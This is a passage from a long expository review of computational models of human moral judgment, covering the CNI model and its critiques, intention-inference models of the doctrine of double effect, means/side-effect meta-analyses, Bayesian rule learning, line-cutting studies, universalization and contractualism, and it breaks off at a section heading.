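Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubt that a preference for inaction is separate from deontology. "First, do no harm" is a moral rule, and following it often leads to inaction when every option hurts somebody. They also cite evidence that reluctance to act explains only part of people's refusals. In a 1990 experiment by Ilana Ritov and Baron, many people opposed a vaccine that would kill some children, even though it would save more. Opposition was much weaker when the vaccine would kill only children who were already susceptible to dying of the disease. The action and the numbers were the same, so people were objecting to more than acting itself.

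Another objection concerns the versions in which the norm favours acting. In the original transplant dilemma, a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs. In these versions, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing a patient is probably much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague. Intervening also has other possible consequences, such as undermining the colleague's authority or provoking retaliation.

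People may also disagree with the designers about what the norm is. In the abduction dilemma, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone approves a ransom. The designers assumed that the norm favours paying to save a life, but many people believe in a norm against giving in to kidnappers.

Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people what the decision-maker should do in this dilemma, in one about a contagious virus and in three dilemmas of their own. They also asked which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. In the versions where norm and consequences were supposed to agree, 26% to 40% of answers to the two original dilemmas went against both, but only 4% to 9% did when the researchers used each person's own classification. This drop is good evidence that many people read the dilemmas differently from the designers, but it may exaggerate how often this happened.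 People seemed to adjust their view of the rule or the outcome to match their choice, which would make their answers look more consistent with their own classification. People who answered quickly also went against both more often, so some of those answers were probably careless.

The scores also depend on the order of the steps. The tree puts consequences first, so N applies only to answers that consequences have not already determined. Baron and Goodwin invented two groups whose C scores are 0.40 and 0.20 and whose N scores are 0.67 and 0.25, so the groups seem to differ mainly in their response to norms. If the tree puts norms first, the same answers give N scores of 0.40 and 0.20 and C scores of 0.67 and 0.25, and the groups seem to differ mainly in their response to consequences.

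### The reply and later tests

Gawronski and colleagues agreed that the order of C and N is arbitrary, because both orders fit the data equally well. But when they reanalysed the eight studies with N first, 21 of the 24 comparisons gave the same result for statistical significance, and none changed direction. The order could still affect conclusions, as the invented groups show, but it made little difference in these studies.

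They also conceded that the abduction dilemma did not work. In six of the eight studies, changing the norm had no significant effect on answers to it, and in the other two the effect was the opposite of what they expected. Leaving out this dilemma changed the significance of only one comparison. Their best evidence for the model was that it fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested the fit on answers combined across dilemmas. In the torture dilemma, better consequences raised acceptance by 49 points when the participant would do the torturing, but by only 24 points when he would be stopping his partner. A single C can't reproduce both figures. Averaging over all six dilemmas reduces the gap to three points. In their second response, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accepted that the model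 fits fairly well but argued that a model can fit that well and still give misleading scores.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested whether C and N stay the same across the four versions. Two possible answers in four versions provide only four independent percentages, too few to estimate separate scores, so they let participants skip a dilemma when uncertain, which raised the number to eight. Both experiments, the first with 486 participants, found that C and N varied between versions. They also found that differences in psychopathic traits completely accounted for the link between gender and the scores, which changes how to read the gap between men and women in the earlier table.

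Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer revised the model again in *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026). They point out that the benefit of acting may be saving five lives in one version of a dilemma and avoiding mild discomfort in another, so there is no reason to expect consequences to determine the answer equally often in both. The best version of their earlier model has four C scores and two N scores, plus one score each for inaction and skipping. Their new model also represents people who feel torn between consequences and norms. In one of its validation studies, the amount of conflict people felt differed between versions in a way that the CNI model can't easily explain.

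### What an N score means

N is the probability that a norm determines the answer, given that consequences have not. It resembles a rule more than a weight because whenever the norm takes effect, it settles the answer, however large the benefit.

N is the probability of following the norm when consequences do not determine the response. Baron and Goodwin give an example in which a health plan can either offer everyone a test that saves 1,000 lives or offer half its members a test that saves 1,100. Suppose half the respondents choose equal treatment, the other half choose to save more lives, and nobody picks a test that is worse on both counts. Then N is 1, although only half the respondents followed the norm. The I parameter cannot be estimated, because it depends on answers that go against both considerations.

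An N score also combines several norms. The table shows how much each change raised acceptance of acting in the six dilemmas of the first study, averaged over the two relevant comparisons.

| Dilemma | Better consequences | Norm favours acting instead of opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 8 points | 49 points |
| Vaccine | 13 points | 25 points |
| Immune deficiency | 8 points | 20 points |
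| Torture | 37 points | 15 points |
| Assisted suicide | 28 points | 12 points |
| Abduction | 28 points | −11 points |

The study's overall N of about 0.23 describes none of these dilemmas particularly well. Someone could get a middling score by always refusing to kill patients for their organs while treating torture as a matter of costs and benefits. Gawronski and colleagues accept that N measures only whether answers conform to norms, not whether people had a norm in mind. They say that emotional reactions to causing harm could produce the same score.

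N also doesn't measure how much benefit it would take to change someone's mind. Suppose every dilemma involves killing one person to save five, or to achieve something trivial. One woman counts any killing, by her or anyone else, as badly as eight other deaths. She won't kill to save five, and she will stop anyone else who tries to. Her N is 1 and her C is 0, the same scores as a perfect rule-follower, although she would kill one person to save nine. If half the dilemmas had more than eight lives at stake, her C would rise to 0.5 and her N would stay at 1. Under the model, those scores would mean that she followed consequences half the time and a norm the rest of the time, even though she weighed lives in every case.

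Another woman has an absolute side constraint against killing that applies only to her own actions. She stops someone else from killing if the killing would achieve something trivial, but not if it would save five lives. No set of CNI scores can reproduce her answers. If the dilemmas include equal numbers of each version, the best-fitting scores are a C of 1/3, an N of 1/2 and an I of 1. Her N score is half that of the woman who would kill to save nine, even though her own rule against killing is absolute.

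## Models of intention and the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Some Catholic thinkers have used it to explain why a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb to save her life, knowing that the fetus will die, although they believe that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, gives four conditions. An act is permissible if:

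- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones;
- there is no way to produce the good effects without the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not out of proportion to the good ones.

Only the last condition requires weighing lives against lives. A person who accepts the doctrine does compare the numbers, but saving more lives cannot justify an act that fails one of the other conditions.

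### The side track and the loop

In the switch case, which modellers often call the side-track case, the trolley kills one man instead of five. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main line just before the five. The trolley would still reach them, but it hits a man on the loop and his body stops it.

In both the side-track and loop cases, the agent throws a switch, one man dies and five people live. Any model whose only inputs are the numbers killed and saved must therefore treat the cases alike, whatever its weights. Adding a penalty for acting doesn't distinguish them, because the act is the same. Yet in earlier experiments by the legal scholar John Mikhail, people judged throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case. The doctrine could explain this difference because the agent's plan in the loop case depends on the man being hit, whereas on the side track it would still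 work if he jumped clear.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) turned this explanation into a computational model. After an agent has acted, the model infers what she intended and then whether her action was permissible.

### A diagram of the agent's plan

The model represents a dilemma as an influence diagram, a network of causes and effects with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, state nodes are events such as the trolley hitting someone, and utility nodes represent how good or bad the results are for the agent. In the side track case, throwing the switch determines which way the trolley goes, which determines who is hit, who dies and how much utility the agent gets. If she values each life at 1, saving the five adds 5 to her utility and losing the man subtracts 1. Throwing the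 switch itself subtracts a very small amount, so she won't do it for no reason.

The model assumes that the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. It takes the best outcome she can expect from that plan and identifies which parts of it she intended. To do this, it removes nodes from the diagram and recalculates her best plan. If the plan changes, the removed nodes count as intended. The model uses the smallest set of nodes whose removal changes the plan, so that irrelevant events don't count as intended just because they were removed along with an important one.

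When the man is on the side track, she would still throw the switch if the nodes for his being hit and killed were removed, so his death is a side effect. If the nodes for the five were removed, she would have no reason to throw it, so she intends to save them.

The loop case has one more causal link, because hitting the man stops the trolley. Throwing the switch saves nobody without the hit, so the model classifies the hit as intended. But the plan would work just as well if he survived the hit, so under the model the agent did not intend to kill him.

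Plans can also have several steps. In a layout that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the side-side track, one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards five people, which looks terrible unless she also intends to throw the second. An observer must know her intention to count the expected deaths.

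### Working out what Hank wanted

Observers usually don't know an agent's values. The model infers them by inverse planning, which means asking which goals would make the action a sensible plan. For a group of n strangers on one track, the value that the agent puts on their survival is

D = n k e.

Here k is 1 if he wants them to live and −1 if he wants them dead, and e is noise from an exponential distribution. With probability 0.1 he wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise he wants the people on each track dead with probability 0.05, independently of the other track.

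Suppose Hank, the agent in the experiment's stories, throws the switch, killing one stranger and saving five. If we ignore the small penalty for throwing the switch, he throws it whenever D is higher for the main track than for the side track. The published settings give the following probabilities.

| What Hank wants | Probability beforehand | Chance that he throws the switch | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
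| Everyone to live | 0.812 | 5/6 | 0.677 |
| The five to live, the man to die | 0.043 | 1 | 0.043 |
| The five to die, the man to live | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone to die | 0.102 | 1/6 | 0.017 |

The last column adds up to 0.737. The rows in which Hank wants the man dead contribute 0.060 of that, so the chance that he intended harm is 0.060/0.737, or about 8%.

If Hank's brother is on one of the tracks, the observer also considers whether Hank follows a norm of valuing loved ones more. The model gives this a prior probability of 0.55, and a Hank who follows the norm values his brother as much as 30 strangers. The norm offers an innocent explanation for some actions that would otherwise look malicious.

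### Combining intention with the number of lives

The model turns the chance of harmful intent, P, into a score for intention:

per_intention = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(1 − P − 0.7))).

In this formula e is the constant 2.718 again. A separate score depends on Δ, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

per_utility = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3Δ)).

The predicted probability that someone calls the act permissible is a weighted average,

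per_full = 0.8 per_intention + 0.2 per_utility.

When Hank kills one stranger to save five, the intention score is 0.82 and the utility score is 0.77, so the prediction is 81%. The same steps give the other rows below.

| What Hank does | Chance that he intended harm | Net lives saved | Predicted to be permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one stranger to save five | 8% | 4 | 81% |
| Kills five strangers to save one | 49% | −4 | 22% |
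| Kills five strangers to save his brother | 17% | −4 | 62% |

The number of lives matters more than its weight of 0.2 suggests, because it also affects the inference about Hank. Few people with decent values would kill five strangers to save one, so if Hank does, it is much more likely that he wanted them dead. His brother's presence gives him another motive.

Intention is a weighted term in this formula, but it doesn't behave like a weight in a simple sum. If Hank certainly intended harm, the intention score is almost zero. Because the utility score can't exceed 1, the act's predicted permissibility then can't exceed about 21%, however many lives it saves. With these settings, no number of lives saved can outweigh an intended harm enough to make most people accept the act.

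### The experiment and its rivals

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The stories used 11 combinations of people on the two tracks. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track held a single person. Participants read that Hank had thrown the switch and said whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether he probably believed that all lives are equal or that only loved ones matter.

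Throwing the switch was more acceptable when it saved more people and killed fewer. It was less acceptable when it killed the brother, and saving him became less acceptable as more strangers died. In every combination, more people thought Hank had acted to save than to kill. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97.

That is a very close fit, but the analysts had to set nine parameters, including the four in the two scoring formulas. They reported that a version without the weight of 0.8 and the separate probabilities of malice towards each track still reached 0.95. The data therefore provide little evidence about how people combine intentions with numbers.

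The paper plots its model's predictions beside those of an intention-only model and a numbers-only model, which considers only the number of lives, but it reports no separate fit for either. The numbers-only model must give the same answer whether Hank saves a stranger or his brother, as long as the same number of people die. Participants answered these cases very differently when two strangers would die, so the model clearly fails. It is also a weak rival, because a weighted model could value a brother more than a stranger. The intention-only model is a stronger rival. Its predictions for the three cases in the table are 82%, 21% and 72%, all fairly close to the full model's.

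The more serious limitation is that all 11 combinations used the side track, so no one's body ever stopped the trolley. The experiment shows that people's judgments of permissibility vary with their guesses about an agent's motives, but it didn't test whether they object to using a death as a means. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model's predictions only with the direction of earlier results.

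People may also reason in the opposite direction, condemning an act first and then calling its effects intended. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. If participants disapproved of killing five people to save one and then decided that Hank must have wanted them dead, their judgments of intention and morality would be correlated even though the first had not shaped the second.

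### A version that forbids intended harm

Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 thesis replaced the weighted average with a rule that an act becomes impermissible if any one of several things is wrong with it. The formula simplifies to

P(permissible) = P(meant to help) × (1 − P(meant to harm)) / (1 + G),

where G is how much worse the agent's choice was than the best one available, measured by the values that the observer thinks the agent holds. An act that minimizes harm has a G of 0. If the agent certainly meant to harm someone, the result is zero, no matter how many lives the act saves. This is a constraint against intended harm, softened only by uncertainty about what was intended.

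The thesis tested this version on 58 dilemmas in three studies. One extended the brother experiment to cases where Hank leaves the switch alone. Another used the side-side track and varied the chance that the further switch was broken from 0% to 100%. With five people on the side track and a 40% chance of failure, someone who plans to throw both switches accepts an average of two deaths to avoid one certain death. Participants found acts less permissible as the expected number of deaths rose, and they inferred that an agent who took the gamble liked risk. They usually judged inaction more leniently than action, except when the further switch was sure to work and Hank could have saved everybody. The third study put valuable equipment on the tracks to see what people inferred about a train company's owner. None of the 58 dilemmas was a loop case, so the studies don't test the prohibition in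 the cases that matter most to the doctrine.

Some philosophers doubt that intentions affect permissibility. T. M. Scanlon imagines someone who saves a political opponent's mother only to stop the opponent from inheriting money for his campaign. The rescuer's reason is bad, but Scanlon thinks saving her is still permissible. On this view, researchers who ask about Hank's motives learn what people think of Hank, and they need to ask separately whether anyone in his position may throw the switch.

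### Rules that apply to a description of the act

Mikhail's theory of moral grammar places the doctrine in a different part of the mind, among the moral rules people apply to an act once they have analysed it. He proposes that people analyse an act unconsciously, as speakers analyse a sentence, sorting what happens into means, ends and side effects. The rules they then apply include prohibitions on homicide and on battery, which is striking someone without consent. The doctrine permits a prohibited act when it is a side effect, the good outweighs the bad and no morally better alternative exists.

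The mention of battery matters in the loop case because, if the doctrine forbade only intended deaths, the agent could reply that she intended the man to be hit and was sorry that he died. The same excuse would work for pushing a man off a bridge. Mikhail's version rules out this excuse because hitting the man is itself a battery, and she needs it to happen.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, found that whether a harm counts as intended depends on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. In their definition, someone intends to affect a result if, once that result is fixed at the value her act would give it, some alternative becomes at least as good as acting. In the loop version of the trolley problem, if the trolley's hitting the man is fixed, the trolley stops even when the person at the switch does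 nothing. She no longer has a reason to throw the switch, so the hit is intended. If only the man's death is fixed, the trolley still kills the five unless she acts, so the death is not intended.

But an analyst might use one variable for both hitting the man and killing him. Holding his death fixed then also stops the trolley, so the death counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this simpler diagram is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The verdict can therefore change without any change in her values or actions.

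The intentions inferred from a choice also depend on which alternatives it is compared with. In one of their examples, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves one. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only the rescue. If the comparison includes saving two, which morality seems to require, he also intends to protect his shoes. That comparison introduces moral assumptions before any rule about intentions is applied.

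Their definition of blame doesn't use intention. Let δ be how much an act raises the probability of a bad result compared with an alternative. The degree of blame is

δ (N − c) / N,

where c is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent and N sets how far cost excuses her. The analyst uses whichever alternative gives the highest figure. Throwing the switch raises the chance of the man's death from 0 to 1, so if leaving it alone costs nothing extra, the agent is fully blameworthy for that death in both the side-track and loop cases. Only the definition of intention separates them. The paper offers these as ingredients of moral responsibility and doesn't combine them into a verdict about permissibility.

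Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects nonmoral judgments, and that it influences moral judgments mainly through what people think the agent intended. This fits better with a model in which people infer intentions before judging the act than with the idea that the distinction belongs to a specifically moral faculty.

### How much difference do means and side effects make?

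Comparing pushing a man with turning a trolley exaggerates the effect of the doctrine, because only pushing involves touching the victim. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three principles separately: that harm is worse when caused by action than by inaction, worse as a means than as a side effect, and worse with physical contact. They found that people generally mentioned action and contact when explaining their judgments, but not the difference between means and side effects. If people follow the doctrine, many can't state it, so asking for their reasons may not reveal it.

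Adding a boulder to the loop gives a cleaner comparison. In the Man-in-Front case, the boulder is behind the man and would stop the trolley without him, so hitting him is a side effect. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used both cases in a large web study. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) compares these results with those of Mikhail, Zimmerman (2013) and an unpublished study by May. The table shows how many people called the sacrifice permissible.

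| Study | Loop | Man-in-Front |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

The results may be compatible, because small studies can easily miss an effect of this size. In the web study, the odds of calling the sacrifice permissible were about twice as high with the boulder. May's study found no difference, but its 95% confidence interval for the same odds ratio ran from about 0.4 to 2.6, which includes a doubling.

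Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They analysed three kinds of study separately and split each by whether the harm used as a means involved personal contact. The table gives the difference in standardized units for rating scales and as an odds ratio for yes-or-no answers.

| Kind of study | Contact in the means case | No contact |
|---|---|---|
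| Same people rate both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rate each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes-or-no answers | About 7 | 2.2 |

The paper gives a ratio of 19.48 for the yes-or-no studies with contact, but that figure falls outside its own confidence interval. The interval and the test statistic both imply a ratio of about 7.

The figures without contact are the better estimate of what the doctrine adds, and all three differ significantly from zero. In the studies with contact, the victim of the side effect was not touched, so the larger differences combine the effects of contact and means. Those differences can't show by themselves whether contact makes people care more about means or is another thing they object to. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that the two factors interact, and Greene suggests that together they trigger an alarm about typical acts of violence.

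Feltz and May consider a more favourable reading, in which contact merely helps people notice that someone is being used. They also point out that violence can't fully explain the effect, because some studies found it when only property was damaged. For example, people may accept diverting spilled bleach from five rare books even though it will ruin another, but object to using someone's book to block the bleach.

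An effect this small is hard to reconcile with the models of intention. If hitting the man on the loop counts as intended harm, the 2015 formula predicts that only 16% of people will find it permissible, and the thesis's formula predicts that nobody will. Between 48% and 89% actually did. Lowering the weight on intention from 0.8 to about 0.2 would reproduce the 16-point gap in the web study. But it would also raise the maximum predicted share of people who find intended harm permissible from 21% to 80%, so saving more lives could persuade most people to accept it. The same formula can therefore treat intended harm as nearly forbidden or as one drawback among several, depending on the weight on intention, which the experiment with Hank's brother could not estimate well.

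The percentages also do not show that everyone gives a small weight to whether a death is used as a means. The web study would have found the same 16-point gap if a sixth of people absolutely refused to use someone as a means and the rest ignored the distinction. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to give the same participants both the loop and Man-in-Front cases and vary the number of people saved in each. There is already some evidence that the number saved matters when a death is a means. Harry's plan, described earlier, required a bystander's death, and more people approved of it when it saved more lives.

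### A term that is always zero

An analyst can include the doctrine in a weighted model by adding a term w_m m to the score for acting, where m is the number of people killed as a means. The invented penalty of −7 for pushing the man off the bridge worked much like this term. But someone has to describe the act as a plan before the analyst can count m.

In the Moral Machine's published scenarios, m is always zero, because no victim's body stops the car. When the car kills its passengers by hitting a concrete barrier, the barrier stops it, like the boulder behind the man on the loop. The term w_m m therefore adds nothing to any option's score. The forty million decisions fit every value of w_m equally well, so a Bayesian model's posterior for w_m would be the same as its prior.

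The site's measure of preference for staying on course depends on whether the car changes direction, which happens in both the side-track and loop cases, so it can't show whether visitors distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect. A visitor who would turn the trolley onto a side track but never use a man's body to stop it could make the same choices on the site as someone who sees no difference between the two acts.

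## How people learn moral rules and judge exceptions to them

Psychologists disagree about where the distinctions in people's moral rules come from. Greene traces the refusal to push the man off the footbridge to an emotional alarm. Other researchers, inspired by linguistics, propose an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people could learn the distinctions from examples by ordinary statistical inference. The Bayesian models of the Moral Machine also learn from examples, but they can only learn weights, whereas the learner in Nichols and Kumar's account has to work out what a rule forbids.

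### Learning a rule from its violations

Suppose a child at a new school sees a teacher scold pupils who tracked mud onto the hall carpet. The rule may be "do not put mud on the carpet", which psychologists call act-based because it forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. Or the rule may be "do not let there be mud on the carpet", which also forbids walking past mud that somebody else left. Anyone who tracks mud in breaks both rules, so the scoldings fit either rule.

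The child can still tell them apart by using the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If examples are random draws from everything a rule forbids, any one example is more probable under a rule that forbids less. Say there are four ways to put mud on the carpet and eight ways to leave it there. A scolding for one particular way of putting it there then has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one. If p is the probability that the child gave the narrow rule at the start, then after n scoldings for putting mud on the carpet it becomes

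P(narrow) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1/3)^n).

| Scoldings | Child starts at 50% | Child starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% |

The child can infer that leaving mud somewhere is allowed without being told. If leaving it were also forbidden, there would be only a one-in-27 chance that three scoldings in a row would all be for putting mud there. A single scolding for leaving it would rule out the narrow rule, which forbids only putting it there.

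*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, describes experiments in which participants read examples of someone breaking a rule by doing something that caused an outcome. Participants then applied the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent an outcome. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example.

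That is quicker than the size principle alone would suggest. With the numbers above, a child with no initial preference would reach only 75% after one example, and she would have to start at 75% to reach 90%. Participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this expectation, though it could be innate. Because most rules that people learn are act-based, they form an "overhypothesis", a belief about what rules are usually like, and apply it to the next rule. Nichols develops the approach in *Rational rules* (2021), where he also uses statistical learning to explain why people believe they may do whatever no rule forbids.

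The size principle works only if the examples are a fair sample of violations. Teachers may be much more likely to notice a pupil who tracks mud in than one who walks past it. If, even under the broad rule, nine scoldings in ten would be for tracking mud in, three such scoldings raise the probability of the narrow rule from 50% to only 58%. Calling the learner "rational" means that they draw a sensible conclusion about which rule people are following, not that the rule is a good one.

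### How strong is a learned rule?

An act-based rule has the form of a side constraint. A rule against killing forbids the woman on the footbridge from pushing the man but doesn't require her to save the five. She could have learned the rule without ever comparing one death with five.

But a learner who knows which acts a rule covers may still not know how strong it is, and the size principle helps little with that. "Never kill an innocent person" forbids more than "never kill an innocent person unless this saves many lives", so the principle favours the rule with the exception when the examples fit both. If a learner starts out 50% confident in each rule, and one possible killing in ten would save many lives, then 20 examples of wrongful killing that saved nobody should make her 89% confident in the rule with the exception. If only one killing in a thousand would save many lives, which is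 more realistic, the same examples should make her only 50.5% confident. Examples of ordinary wrongdoing therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a rule is absolute, and she would have to learn that from what people think about exceptions.

### When may someone cut in line?

Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, later worked with Levine and other colleagues on the rule against cutting in line. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022), they wrote 25 short stories in which someone wants to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. They recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read the stories from one location and said whether cutting was acceptable in each story.

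The researchers also recorded whether the person wanted the line's main service and whether he had already waited. The table shows six of the twelve deli stories.

| What the person wants | Main service | Already waited |
|---|---|---|
| A new spoon, after dropping his | No | Yes |
| A refill of tap water | No | Yes |
| Another soda | Yes | Yes |
| To report that the bathroom has no toilet paper | No | No |
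| Sugar, urgently, because he is diabetic | Yes | No |
| A sandwich | Yes | No |

The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees from story to story, which Awad and colleagues take as a first hint that people were not using a simple rule. The answers did not match the rule "no cutting", under which people would reject every request. They also did not match "no cutting for the main service", under which people would treat the diabetic customer like the one who wants a sandwich.

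The hint is weak, because averages like these can vary by degrees even when every participant follows a strict rule, as long as the rules differ from person to person. Awad and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what a deli's main service is.

Participants also rated how cutting would affect the first, middle and last people in line, everyone in line combined, and the person who cut. Their answers about how things would go if everyone in that situation cut had the strongest correlation with judgments of acceptability. The benefit to the person cutting had no detectable effect, which would be odd if people were adding up everyone's gains and losses.

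As with the judgments about Hank's intentions, participants may have disapproved of the act first and then decided that it would have bad effects. Half of them gave their ratings before their judgments, and the order made no difference, but they could have formed a judgment as soon as they read the story.

### A network of conditional preferences

To represent these judgments, Awad and colleagues adapted the conditional preference network, or CP-net, a diagram for preferences that depend on circumstances. One of its entries might be "if the meal includes meat, I prefer red wine to white". Their version, the SEP-net, has three layers:

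- scenario variables, such as the location and the reason for cutting;
- evaluation variables, such as the expected effect on the last person in line;
- a preference variable, which here is whether cutting is acceptable.

The preference can depend directly on the scenario, which represents quickly applying a rule, or on the evaluations, which represent slower thought. Judgments about the airport differed significantly from those about the deli and the bathroom, so the researchers drew a direct link from location to preference. But the reasons for cutting in line also differed between locations. No one in the deli stories is in a position like that of a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, so the difference may come from the stories rather than from a rule about airports.

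In a short paper with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the SEP-net with standard machine-learning programs. All the models predicted individual answers that were not in their training data.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SEP-net using tables of past answers | 78.7% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.7% |
| SEP-net using support vector machines | 78.3% |
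| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Group of neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |

Awad and colleagues say that their model outperforms standard methods. It ran faster than XGBoost but was no more accurate, and its lead over the random forest is smaller than the variation between its own test runs. The comparison also omits a model that ignores the ratings and gives the most popular answer to each story, which might do nearly as well. Without that baseline, the accuracy figures can't show whether people's evaluations help predict their answers better than the story alone does.

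### What if everyone felt free to do it?

The question about everyone cutting comes from a theory of moral judgment called universalization. People who universalize judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on problems in which an act is harmful only when many people do it.

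In one story, 20 people are fishing in a lake when a better hook goes on sale. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven use it, the fish population will certainly collapse. John wants to use the hook. Participants said whether this would be acceptable. The researchers varied how many people were interested in using the hook but told participants that the others would not use it.

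Let U(n) be the total utility when n people use the hook, and let m be the number who would use it if they felt free to. The model says that

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(m)) + β)),

where τ sets how strongly utilities affect the judgment and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. Counting the people who would act, instead of imagining that everyone does, avoids absurd results. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but most people don't want to.

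Suppose each user gains 1 as long as the fish survive, a collapse brings total utility to −20, τ is 0.2 and β is −1. The last column shows the results of an ordinary outcome model, which applies the same formula only to what would happen if John were the only one to use the hook.

| People interested, including John | Universalization | Outcome of John's act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 5% | 77% |

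A more pessimistic outcome model assumes that everyone interested will use the hook. Under this model, using it is wrong only if one more user makes things worse, which happens when the number interested is near the number that would make the fish population collapse. Beyond that point, the fish are lost anyway.

Levine and colleagues report that people's judgments followed the pattern that universalization predicts. Their experiments ruled out outcome models, a fixed-rule model, and a model in which people adopt whatever norm is common. They also found evidence of universalization in children.

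In another of their studies, participants read about several kinds of wrongs and chose which explanations were convincing. For problems like overfishing, they accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, unfairness in 32%, and harm to someone in 20%. They also accepted the first explanation in 52% of responses about plain harms such as hitting someone, so people may readily say it about any wrong. The changes in judgment about John are therefore better evidence that people reason this way. The researchers don't claim that universalization is the only or main way people make moral judgments.

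In the fishing story, participants learn exactly what would happen if many people used the hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) left their participants to work this out themselves. They made 39 short videos of a game in which eight players line up to collect water and one leaves the line. One group of 49 people judged whether leaving the line was morally acceptable. The researchers calculated its effects on total welfare, equality and harm, and then simulated what would happen if every player took the shortest path to the water.

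In one video, a player slips past the line onto a narrow path to a well. This increases both total welfare and equality, and the others lose little time, but participants judged it wrong. If everyone had rushed for the path, they would all have been worse off. Kwon and colleagues conclude from the full set of videos that universalization, or considering what would happen if everyone did the same, played an important role alongside actual outcomes. An analyst who looked only at actual outcomes would have to penalize leaving the line heavily in this video and much less in one where there was water for everybody.

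### Rules as ready-made agreements

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, place universalization within a larger theory. Contractualists hold that the right arrangement is one that the people affected would agree to. Bargaining over every decision would take too long, so people use shortcuts. They can agree on a rule and reuse it, or imagine a negotiation instead of holding one. On this theory, people revise a rule or make an exception to it when circumstances change or they find an arrangement that suits everyone better.

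The people in a deli line might agree to let a customer skip the line to replace a dropped spoon, since any of them might drop one someday. If this takes ten seconds and five people are waiting, it delays them by 50 seconds in total and saves the customer a wait of perhaps five minutes. A utilitarian would also allow it because it saves more time than it takes, so cases like this can't distinguish utilitarianism from theories based on agreement.

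The theories come apart when one person's gain is another's loss. In the paper's example, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of what rational bargainers would accept, maximizes the product of their gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is

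x × 2(10 − x),

which is highest when x is 5. They get $5 and $10, for a total of $15. Levine and Chater's team cite experiments in which people who worked together divided resources in roughly this way and considered it fair.

As in the war dilemma, a simple weighted sum can't single out a compromise like the even split. But maximizing the product of the two people's gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, so a utility function with diminishing returns leads to the same choice. As either person's gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no benefit to one person can make up for leaving the other with nothing. Someone who reasoned this way would accept trade-offs in most cases but would always refuse to leave either person with nothing.

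It is less clear how far bargaining can explain rules against killing. Someone with nothing to offer has little bargaining power, but Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that many people think such a person still has basic rights. They don't claim that the theory explains every moral judgment.

### Exceptions that need no weighing

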